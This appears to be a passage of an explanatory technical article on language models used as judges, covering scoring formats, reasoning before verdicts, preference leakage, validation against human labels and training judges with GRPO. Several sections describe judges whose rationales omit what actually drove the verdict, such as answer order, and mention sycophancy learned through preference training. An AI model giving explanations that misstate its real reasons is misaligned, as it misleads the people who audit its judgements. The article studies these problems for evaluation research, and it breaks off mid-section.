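# Language models as judges that reason: explaining their verdicts and detecting preference leakage

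## What a model judge does and why its reasons matter

A model judge is a large language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models, a practice researchers usually call "LLM-as-a-judge". People use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many requests to chatbots, such as for a travel essay or job advice, have no single right answer that a program could check. The model being judged is the candidate. The judge's decision, which may be a score, a preferred answer or a tie, is the verdict, and the explanation that goes with it is the rationale. Many judges are now reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before giving the verdict.

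Besides making ordinary mistakes, a model judge may give a rationale that omits what actually influenced its verdict. It may also overrate a candidate model that was trained on outputs from the judge or a related model.

### One verdict in full

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 judged two answers to an elementary arithmetic problem. The problem was to find the total price of five copies of a science-fiction novel at $20 each, three copies of a history book at $30 each and two copies of a philosophy book at $45 each. One answer was $115 and the other was $295. The prompt contained the question, the two answers labeled Assistant A and Assistant B, and the judging instructions. These were to be impartial, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names,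 begin with a short explanation, and end with a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie.

GPT-4 began its rationale by calling Assistant B's answer correct. It then listed the three subtotals, $100, $90 and $90, gave their total as $295, and ended with the verdict B.

The subtotals are right, but they add up to $280, so both candidates had failed. GPT-4 got $280 when the researchers asked it the same question without the candidates' answers, and they concluded that those answers had misled it. Preferring $295 to $115 isn't unreasonable, since $295 is closer to $280, but the judge called it correct. Someone who saw only the letter B would have recorded a win, while a reader who also had the rationale could find the error in ten seconds.

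### Four formats

The bookshop case is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits questions where quality is easier to compare than to measure, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With *n* candidates, each question has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six candidates and 1,225 for fifty.

In single-answer scoring, also called pointwise scoring or direct assessment, the judge gives each answer its own mark, often from 1 to 10. The number of judgements grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Zheng and colleagues warned that these marks may miss small differences between two good answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge changes. Some tasks still need an absolute mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling and educational feedback among them, whereas pairwise comparison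 is the usual way to collect preferences.

A judge can also work from a reference answer, a solution supplied in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. It also helps where the judge can solve the problem but gets distracted when judging. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions in both answer orders, for a total of twenty judgements. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. When they had GPT-4 first solve each problem on its own and added its solution to the judging prompt as the reference, the failures fell to 3. The sample is small and covers only one model from 2023, but the difference is large.

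*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines rubric-based judging as giving a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion in a list, instead of one overall impression. For the bookshop problem, the criteria might be that the answer gives the total as $280 and that it shows the cost of each title. The judge no longer has to compare two answers or decide what separates a 6 from a 7, and each question can have its own criteria. Benchmarks for instruction-following, research replication and medical conversations already use rubrics.

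The formats can be combined freely. The judges in *RealMath-Eval* grade one student solution at a time against both a rubric and a reference answer, so the result depends much more on missing steps and partial credit than it would in a general comparison.

### From a chatbot benchmark to a training signal

The practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could stand in for human voters. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. They used human votes as the gold label, a verdict from outside the judge that researchers take as correct. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

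Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 gave a different verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. When those cases are counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but neither was very dependable on close calls. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one was much better. A developer comparing two versions of one model is usually near the low end of that range.

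The idea spread quickly anyway. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (LMSYS, 2023) already listed scores assigned by GPT-4 beside a ranking based on 42,000 human votes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) describes judges as a routine tool for ranking models, selecting preference data and supporting development decisions. However, *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that even state-of-the-art judges still deviate systematically from human verdicts.

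*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, documents most of these uses in one project. The developers evaluated their models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares chat answers. They also used judges to choose training data, including preference pairs. Each pair has a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training pushes the model towards the better one. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs were made by having GPT-4.1 pick winners and losers from a pool of 23 open models. A judge also supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. A program can check a maths result or run code, but it can't check general chat this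 way, so the Olmo team had a judge score each chat answer between 0 and 1. Chat made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think.

A judge used only to rank finished models can mislead readers of the ranking. When developers use a judge's verdicts to select training data or set rewards, the next model learns the judge's preferences.

### Reasons before the verdict, and after it

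A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. An explanation written after the verdict therefore cannot have influenced it, and at best reconstructs how the judge reached it. If the judge reasons first, the verdict depends on text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the verdict, though it doesn't have to.

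Judging prompts differ in how much reasoning they ask for before the verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024) compared several judges, including a "vanilla" judge that only names the answer it prefers and one that writes its own solution, analyses both candidates and then decides. Zheng and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to solve each maths problem before grading cut its failures from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. In many of the remaining failures, the judge's own working repeated the mistake in the answers it was grading.

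In the bookshop rationale, GPT-4 declared Assistant B correct in its opening sentence, before it added anything up, and the total it then reached supported that verdict. The verdict effectively came first, even though the prompt asked for the explanation first and the letter B came last.

A third kind of text is the reasoning trace, written by models that developers have trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to think at length before they reply. The trace is usually kept apart from the reply. A judge built on such a model can therefore produce two accounts of a single verdict, a long trace and a short rationale for the reader, and the two may not match. Traces also take a lot of computation to generate. The default judge in *Olmo 3*, Qwen3 32B, ran with its thinking mode off and its output limited to 2,048 tokens.

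Training does not necessarily make a judge's reasoning a more accurate account of how it reached its verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained by checking its output format, the values it extracted and the credit it gave for each criterion. Its free-form reasoning was left unsupervised, so the training rewarded the judge for giving the right credit but not for accurately explaining why it gave it.

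### What people want the reasons for

The most obvious use of a judge's reasons is to find errors, as in the bookshop sum. Reasons also help people contest a score. A student who receives only a 5 out of 10 for a proof has no specific claim to dispute, but if the judge writes that the third step is missing, the student can respond by showing where it is.

Explanations also let an outsider audit many verdicts at once. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, used GPT-4o to sort judges' rationales by the quality each cited. They found less favouritism where judges cited objective qualities such as completeness than where they cited subjective ones such as fairness. This kind of audit assumes that the rationales are accurate. If a rationale cites completeness but bullet points caused the verdict, the audit records the wrong cause.

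A judge's reasons matter even more when its scores are used as rewards, because a developer would like to know what a reward teaches before the model learns it. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone raised scores on that skill but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while a mixture that included judge-scored chat kept both high. The developers credit the judge's reward with keeping the chat answers well formed. That may be right, but AlpacaEval scores also come from a model judge, and a list of rewards between 0 and 1 doesn't show whether the judge favoured clear writing, length or a familiar style.

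Side effects are even harder to foresee. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with its users more than twice as often after training on preference pairs. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less of this agreement than training on pairs built by a simple rule without a judge. A label that only marks one answer as better doesn't reveal such an effect, whoever assigns it, but a stated reason might if it is the real reason for the choice.

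### Convincing, consistent, faithful

People often treat a good explanation as one thing, when a rationale can have any of three properties without the others.

A model judge's explanation is convincing if readers find it reasonable. When a human labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's judgement. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. On their own, the percentages are equally consistent with fluent explanations winning people over.

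A judge is consistent if it reaches the same verdict for the same reasons when run again. A stricter test swaps the order of the two answers, which exposes position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's rate to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues cautioned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, even when the longer answer is worse.

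A rationale is faithful if it states what caused the verdict. In one of the 2023 examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, each time saying that answer covered more ground. It cited topics such as dress code and language for one answer, and forms of address and eye contact for the other. Both rationales read well and cite things that are in the answers. But unless the verdicts differed by chance between runs, the order determined them, and GPT-4 didn't mention it in either rationale.

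A rationale can faithfully report what moved the judge and still give a poor reason for the verdict. The same researchers padded 23 answers by inserting a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained, and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 of them. In one case its rationale called the padded answer more comprehensive, partly because of the reworded definitions. That rationale may well be faithful, and it is far more useful to someone checking the judge than the Japanese example, because the fault is visible. However, readers can't tell whether a rationale is faithful from the text alone. Testing that requires changing what the judge sees and checking how its verdict changes.

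### When the judge has taught the candidate

Suppose model A writes answers to thousands of prompts. Developers train model B on those answers. Then A grades B.

The text that A wrote is synthetic data, and training one model on another's output is called distillation. Here A is the data generator and B is the student. B learns A's formatting and phrasing along with the information in A's text. If A then judges B and gives higher scores to that style, B's score rises for reasons that have little to do with quality. Li and colleagues call this inflation preference leakage.

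The grader at the end of the chain can be A or a model related to A. Li and colleagues count two models as related if they are identical, if one was made by further training the other or by training on its output, or if they belong to the same model family. A family is a set of versions or sizes with a common architecture and largely overlapping training data. Awuni and colleagues studied four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, each in two sizes. They distinguish preference leakage from self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers, and from family preference, where it favours answers by other models in its family. Self-preference and family preference can both occur even if the candidate learned nothing from the judge.

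This chain occurs in real projects, sometimes in several places. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers in the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think and was then the default judge in its reinforcement learning. The overlap does not prove that any score was inflated, and few open models with visible reasoning were available to write such pairs. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one Qwen model rewarded a smaller Qwen model's answers during training and then graded that model on four benchmarks. The competing methods in that study trained against the same judge by default, so their ranking is probably more reliable than their absolute scores. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward and the related GPT-4.1 judged the results.

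The chain is as old as the practice of using language models as judges. In 2023, GPT-4 judged six candidates on MT-Bench, including Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B, and Li and colleagues give Vicuna and Alpaca as examples of GPT-4's students. That connection is public, but most developers do not disclose what their models trained on, so a person choosing a judge often cannot find out whether the candidate was trained on the judge's outputs.

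## Setting up a judge that reasons before it decides

Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot, 500 test questions, and an answer from each version to every question. To have a judge compare the versions, the developer must decide what to show it, when it should reason, how often to run it, and how to check its verdicts against people's. For most of these choices, the more accurate option requires more model calls or longer ones.

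### One answer or two

Comparing the two versions' answers in pairs takes 500 calls. Scoring each answer separately takes 1,000, but the developer can reuse the scores and needs only 500 more calls to evaluate a third version.

Whether a judge is more accurate when it compares two answers or scores each separately seems to depend on its size. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of their tests was RewardBench, which has about 3,000 answer pairs, each with the better answer labeled. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5% of the time when comparing and 88.0% when scoring separately, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 68.6% of the time when comparing and 79.3% when scoring separately. The researchers think a judge needs to be fairly strong to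 make use of a second answer. A compromise is to show both answers in one prompt and ask for a score for each. The Llama judge reached 76.8% this way.

A comparison can also make a trivial difference look decisive. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of good answers in both formats, 50 times each. The average gap between the separate scores for a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale, yet the judges often picked a winner when comparing the answers. A developer who reports only the share of wins should collect separate scores for at least a sample of the pairs, to see how large the difference is.

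### With a rubric or without

A rubric adds little computation, since it only lengthens the prompt, but someone has to write it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, wrote separate rubrics for the parts of RewardBench and gave them to small Qwen 3 models, which increased computation by about a quarter. The rubrics raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter judge from 84% to 95% on safety questions, but only from 77% to 79% on reasoning questions.

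The safety rubrics defined a correct refusal and penalised both hedging and refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out a company's refusal policy from the question alone, so it helps to write the policy down. A rubric helps much less when the judge can't follow the proof it is marking. The judge must also be able to apply the rubric. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 48% to 44% on safety when given one.

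Even a capable judge may mark each criterion and then give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from the marks. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, called schematic adherence, which is the extent to which the explicit criteria account for the overall verdict. A developer who needs a single total can have the judge mark only the criteria and have a program add up the marks with fixed weights.

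### Reasoning before or after the verdict

A judge that gives its verdict first uses the least compute because it can stop after one token, and the developer can still ask for an explanation afterwards. But as Wang and colleagues point out, that explanation won't reflect how likely the other verdicts were. If A and B were almost equally likely and the judge wrote B, a reader won't learn how close the decision was.

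If the reasoning is to come first, the prompt also has to keep the judge from announcing a winner early, as GPT-4 did in the bookshop example. After the question, the criteria and the two answers under neutral labels, the prompt could end like this:

> First solve the problem yourself. Then check each answer against your solution and the criteria, and say where any error occurs. Do not name a preferred answer until you have checked both. On the last line, write only A, B or TIE.

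The fixed last line lets a program read the verdict, but small judges don't always write that line correctly. In the Qwen 3 tests, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge failed to give a readable verdict on 14% of reasoning questions when it thought first, while the 4-billion-parameter judge almost never failed. A developer should count unreadable verdicts separately, because counting them as losses or ties changes the result.

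Some models reason without being told to. Qwen 3 models, for example, write a reasoning trace unless the user turns off thinking mode. Jayarao and colleagues used this switch to compare judges with the same parameters and prompt, with and without thinking. They tested models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the four parts of RewardBench: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each judge compared every pair of responses in both orders. The researchers also tried to improve the non-thinking judges by adding rubrics, three to seven worked examples, or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by combining several runs.

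Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every size: from 52% to 62% for the smallest model, from 68% to 78% for the middle one and from 79% to 90% for the largest. The table gives the 4B judge's accuracy in per cent, with an unweighted average over all four parts. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), relative to the plain prompt.

| Set-up of the 4B judge | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
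|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0× |
| Several runs combined | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0× |
| Seven worked examples | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4× |
| Thinking | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8× |

Few-shot prompting, which here meant giving the judge seven worked examples, gained less than half as much as thinking and took more than four times the computation, because the judge had to read all seven examples before every verdict. This comparison somewhat overstates the computation needed, since the examples are the same each time and a system that stores the processed text could avoid most of the repeated work. The reference answer took only 1.4 times the computation, but this figure presumably leaves out the computation the larger Claude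 model used to write the answers.

The low computational overhead of thinking needs similar caution. Thinking took on average about 1.8 times the computation of the plain prompt at 1.7B and 4B, but 2.2 times at 0.6B. The ratio stays low because both modes read the same long prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tokens instead in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, and found that Qwen3-4B used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many when it reasoned, depending on the dataset.

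Reasoning before a verdict may raise a user's bill by more than it raises the total number of tokens, because written tokens can cost more than read ones. Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 1,000 instead of 50. The total number of tokens rises by a factor of 1.6. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, the verdict costs 4.2 times as much.

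### Does the gain hold for large judges?

The Qwen 3 comparison stops at 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models most developers would now choose as judges. Within that range, the gain from reasoning didn't shrink as the models grew. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two other benchmarks, and their results were less favourable to reasoning. It helped most in maths and coding, but in safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes made verdicts worse. Larger judges were already more accurate without reasoning, so there were fewer cases where choosing the better of the two modes would have changed the outcome.

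The researchers read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify steps. It was mostly redundant when the better answer was obvious. Sometimes it made the verdict worse, because the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the question.

Large judges also have little room to improve on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with their built-in reasoning off, and both agreed with about 94% of the benchmark's labels, so they could gain at most about six points. There is more room on JudgeBench, whose harder pairs have objectively correct answers, because GPT-5.4 agreed with 81% of the labels there. This fits the view in *JudgeBench* that using more computation for each judgement is a promising way to improve judges on hard pairs. *Think-J* (2025) also reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 86.5% to 90.5% on RewardBench,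 but this gain came from training the judge to think rather than switching on a reasoning mode.

None of these studies tested a large current reasoning model with and without reasoning on the same cases. A strong judge probably gains little from reasoning on everyday chat and more on maths, code and other answers that need checking. A developer can test this on a few hundred cases before paying for reasoning on all of them.

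A judge can also switch between the two modes depending on the question. In the Qwen 3 comparison, the 4B judge was right in both modes on 93% of ordinary chat pairs. On reasoning questions, only the thinking mode was right in 17% of cases, and only the non-thinking mode in 2%. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program called a router to predict from the question and answers whether reasoning is worth the extra computation. They trained it to maximise accuracy while keeping average computation within a set limit, and to allow for later questions that differ from the training questions. On questions like those in training, it matched or beat the accuracy of a judge that always reasoned, with roughly half the computation.

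### When reasoning narrows the scores

The best evidence against asking for reasoning comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied the information that a judge's final score leaves out. Before writing a score, a judge assigns a probability to every possible one. Suppose it gives the first answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the second a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but the first answer wins on the probability-weighted average, 7.4 to 6.9.

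This average did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, formats and datasets. Much of the difference came from ties. When the models scored on a nine-point scale without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Asking for a brief explanation before the score concentrated the judge's probabilities on a narrower range of scores. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, the standard deviation of its score distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.10 without an explanation and 0.04 with one. Once the judge has written an argument, it mostly commits to the score that fits, and the probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty. With the weighted average, judges that gave no explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 scoring cases.

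Reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy mostly in small models, and only in some setups. With separate scores and the weighted average, leaving out the explanation raised Llama 3.1 8B from 72.7% to 79.3% on RewardBench, but GPT-4o only from 87.4% to 88.0%. When the developer used GPT-4o's most likely score instead, the explanation helped slightly. It also helped small judges that had to name the better of two answers directly. In that setup, Llama 3.1 8B got 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without.

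The experiment also used short explanations from models not trained to reason at length, so it doesn't contradict the Qwen 3 result. A judge that comments briefly on two proofs is unlikely to find an error that it would find by attempting the problem in full. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether long reasoning traces narrow the scores in the same way, or whether averaging several reasoned runs would restore the spread. Their method also needs token probabilities, which most providers in the 21-judge study by Norman and colleagues don't make available.

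When a judge's scores will serve as rewards or decide close rankings, and the probabilities are available, the weighted average without reasoning is worth trying. The drawback is that the judge gives no rationale, or writes one only after scoring.

### Both answer orders

Choosing at random which answer comes first protects against position bias without adding any calls. Over 500 questions, the advantage of coming first roughly cancels out, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. This matters if someone will read the rationale or train on the label.

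Running every pair in both orders takes 1,000 calls instead of 500 and shows which verdicts stay the same when the order is swapped. The developer then has to combine the two results. Zheng and colleagues counted a changed verdict as a tie, which is easy to explain but discards the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 65% in favour of A. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues got 73% accuracy on RewardBench by averaging the probabilities before picking a winner, and 57% by picking a winner in each order and then combining the picks. Their scoring gave half a point for a tie, so turning conflicts into ties lowered the second figure.

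Swapping the order of the answers is still necessary when the judge reasons or is a better model. Thinking made the Qwen 3 4B judge more consistent between orders, but Wang and colleagues found that brief explanations made severe position bias more common. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate judges reversed fewer verdicts after a swap but still reversed some.

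### One run or several

A judge can also change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that scores from repeated runs varied so much that in the worst case they were almost arbitrary. Yagubyan measured this with the flip rate, the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

*flip rate* = 1 − (runs giving the most common verdict) / (all runs)

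If 43 of 50 runs prefer A, the flip rate is 14%. The average over the 29 pairs was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while about a quarter of the pairs were above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately picked closely matched answers, so flip rates should be lower on ordinary test sets. He also shuffled the answer order between runs, so position bias, rather than chance, may explain some of the flips. Setting the temperature (how randomly a model picks its next token) to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it.

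In this small study, a majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs. For the developer with 500 questions, that means 5,500 calls. Since most pairs are stable, it makes more sense to run each pair once in each order and add runs only where the two verdicts conflict. Splitting the extra runs evenly between the two orders avoids reintroducing position bias.

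A stable majority can still be wrong, because a judge that misreads a proof once is likely to misread it again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* accounts for this by modeling errors as correlated between runs. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of three runs would be right 78% of the time with independent errors, but only 71% with a correlation of 0.5, for three times the price of a single run. In the table above, too, combining several runs raised the 4B judge's accuracy by less than a point.

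### Tools or none

A tool lets the judge check something instead of reasoning about it. With a calculator, GPT-4 would have got the bookshop sum right. A judge of code can run tests, and a judge of factual answers can search for a source.

Every tool call adds delay and more text for the judge to read, and running a candidate's code safely requires an isolated environment. The judge can also test the wrong thing or misread the result. If one test settles the whole question, the developer can use it instead of the judge. Tools are most useful in mixed cases, such as a program that must be both correct and well explained. In these cases, the developer can run the tests first and put the results in the prompt, so that the judge can't skip the tests. The judge's rationale is also easier to check if this evidence can't change once scoring starts.

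The Qwen 3 comparison didn't include tools, but it did include reference answers, which are a partial substitute because they also give the judge something to check against. They raised the 4B judge's score on reasoning questions from 77% to 86%, about halfway to the 96% it reached by thinking.

### Checking the judge against people

Whatever the settings, the developer needs to check the judge's verdicts against gold labels from people on a sample of the actual test cases. Preferably, at least two people label each case without seeing the judge's verdicts. How often they agree with each other indicates how much agreement to expect from the judge. The developer should set some of the labels aside until the prompt is final. Yagubyan found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases he tested, so a developer who keeps rewording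 until the judge matches the labels may be fitting the prompt to those particular cases.

The obvious measure is the share of cases where judge and human agree. Its weakness is that two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

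Suppose the judge and the human each choose A half the time. By chance, they would both choose A in 25% of cases and both choose B in 25%, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. If they actually agree in 80% of cases, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

Now suppose that both choose A 90% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. This judge does slightly worse than chance.

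Norman and colleagues applied this correction to about 541,000 judgements. They ran 21 judges from nine providers, including models released as late as March 2026, on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the human labels ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 and was about 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge.

The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. MT-Bench has three possible labels (A, B and tie), and the researchers put chance agreement at about one third. With 85% observed agreement, that would give a kappa of about 0.78, far above the 0.48 they report as typical. The likely reason is that their raw figure leaves out cases that humans called ties, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.48 with one-third chance agreement corresponds to about 65% observed agreement,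 close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties. If so, ties account for about 20 points of the gap and chance for about 17. The practical advice still holds, but a developer should report how ties were handled along with kappa.

The choice of benchmark made a large difference too. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record correctness. The 21 judges' kappas were also much more spread out on JudgeBench, ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. The researchers therefore recommend validating a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind. They turned off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it, so their rankings may not hold with reasoning on.

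They also recommend at least three repeated runs, but warn against taking repeatability as proof of quality. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the judges they tested for this, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench. It also had the worst position bias, with one position winning about 69% of the time instead of the 50% expected from an unbiased judge.

A developer's own sample has to be large enough to support the comparison. With 200 labelled pairs and 80% agreement, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%. That interval is narrow enough to reject a bad judge, but the raw agreement of all 21 judges on MT-Bench would fall inside it.

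## Training a judge to reason

Prompting a judge to check both answers before choosing can't make it better at checking. A developer with thousands of comparisons whose correct verdicts are known can train the judge through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects finished rationales and trains the judge to write similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only the correct verdicts, lets the judge work out its own reasoning, and rewards it when its verdict is correct. Many projects use supervised fine-tuning to prepare the judge for reinforcement learning.

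### Copying written rationales

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example contains a question, two answers, a rationale and a verdict. Training makes the judge more likely to write that rationale and verdict, token by token. Preference datasets seldom include human-written rationales, so developers usually get them from a stronger model.

A small number of training examples can be enough. *Think-J* cut 10,000 answer pairs down to 707 by keeping those that the judge had got wrong at least once in three tries, then removing near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote the rationales. Training on these 707 examples raised Llama 3 8B from 68.8% to 76.5% on RewardBench, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 77.4% to 80.0%.

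DeepSeek-R1 produced a long stretch of reasoning for each pair, followed by a short explanation summarising it. The researchers deleted the reasoning and trained the judge on the explanation alone. After reinforcement learning, the Llama judge reached 84.1%, compared with 78.7% when it had first been trained on the full text. But the explanation's role also changed, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote it after working out a verdict, while the new judge writes the same kind of text without reasoning beforehand.

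In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took their rationales from a discussion among several models. Each model first judges the pair of answers alone. If the models disagree, they read each other's views and respond, and if they still disagree, a final judge decides. In one example, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours, and both candidate answers are 16 hours. One panel member preferred the second answer because it was clearer. Another pointed out that shirts dry side by side, so both answers are wrong, and the final judge declared a tie. The researchers then trained a single model with 14 billion parameters to write entire discussions like this, including every speaker's part.

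They also compared what different training texts add to the same starting model, Qwen3 14B. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench when trained on bare verdicts, 88.1% with one model's rationales, and 89.5% with panel discussions. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style, the scores were 76.3%, 77.6% and 83.8%. One model's rationales therefore added very little to the verdicts. Panel discussions added more, but they are also longer, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from length.

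Developers usually discard rationales that end in the wrong verdict. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions from 20,000 pairs this way. The filter still keeps bad reasoning when the verdict is right. A judge trained on these rationales also learns from whichever model wrote them, and may inherit that model's preferences.

Fine-tuning a judge to copy examples may help less on questions that need reasoning. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into five categories and found that fine-tuning improved a judge less in categories where more of the questions needed reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on five data points and a trend line that explains about half the variation.

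### Rewarding the verdict

The usual algorithm for the second route is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. One round of training goes like this:

1. The developer takes a pair of answers whose gold label is known.
2. The judge writes several rationales and verdicts for the pair, which can differ from run to run.
3. A program compares each verdict with the gold label and gives each sample a reward.
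4. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the judge's parameters to make the above-average samples more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 gives the relative advantage of sample *i*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the sample's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Older methods train a second model to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average.

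Suppose the judge compares two answers to the bookshop problem, where A gives the correct total of $280 and B gives $295. The judge writes four samples, and each one with the correct verdict gets a reward of 1.

| Sample | Rationale | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the subtotals and gets $280 | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Multiplies out each title and gets $280 | A | 1 | +0.58 |
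| 3 | Adds nothing up, and claims that B leaves out the history books | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Adds wrongly and gets $295 | B | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58 and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.43 = −1.73. If only one sample had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the other three would have got −0.58 each, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the judge would have learned nothing from the pair. TIR-Judge's training, described below, therefore leaves out pairs that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong.

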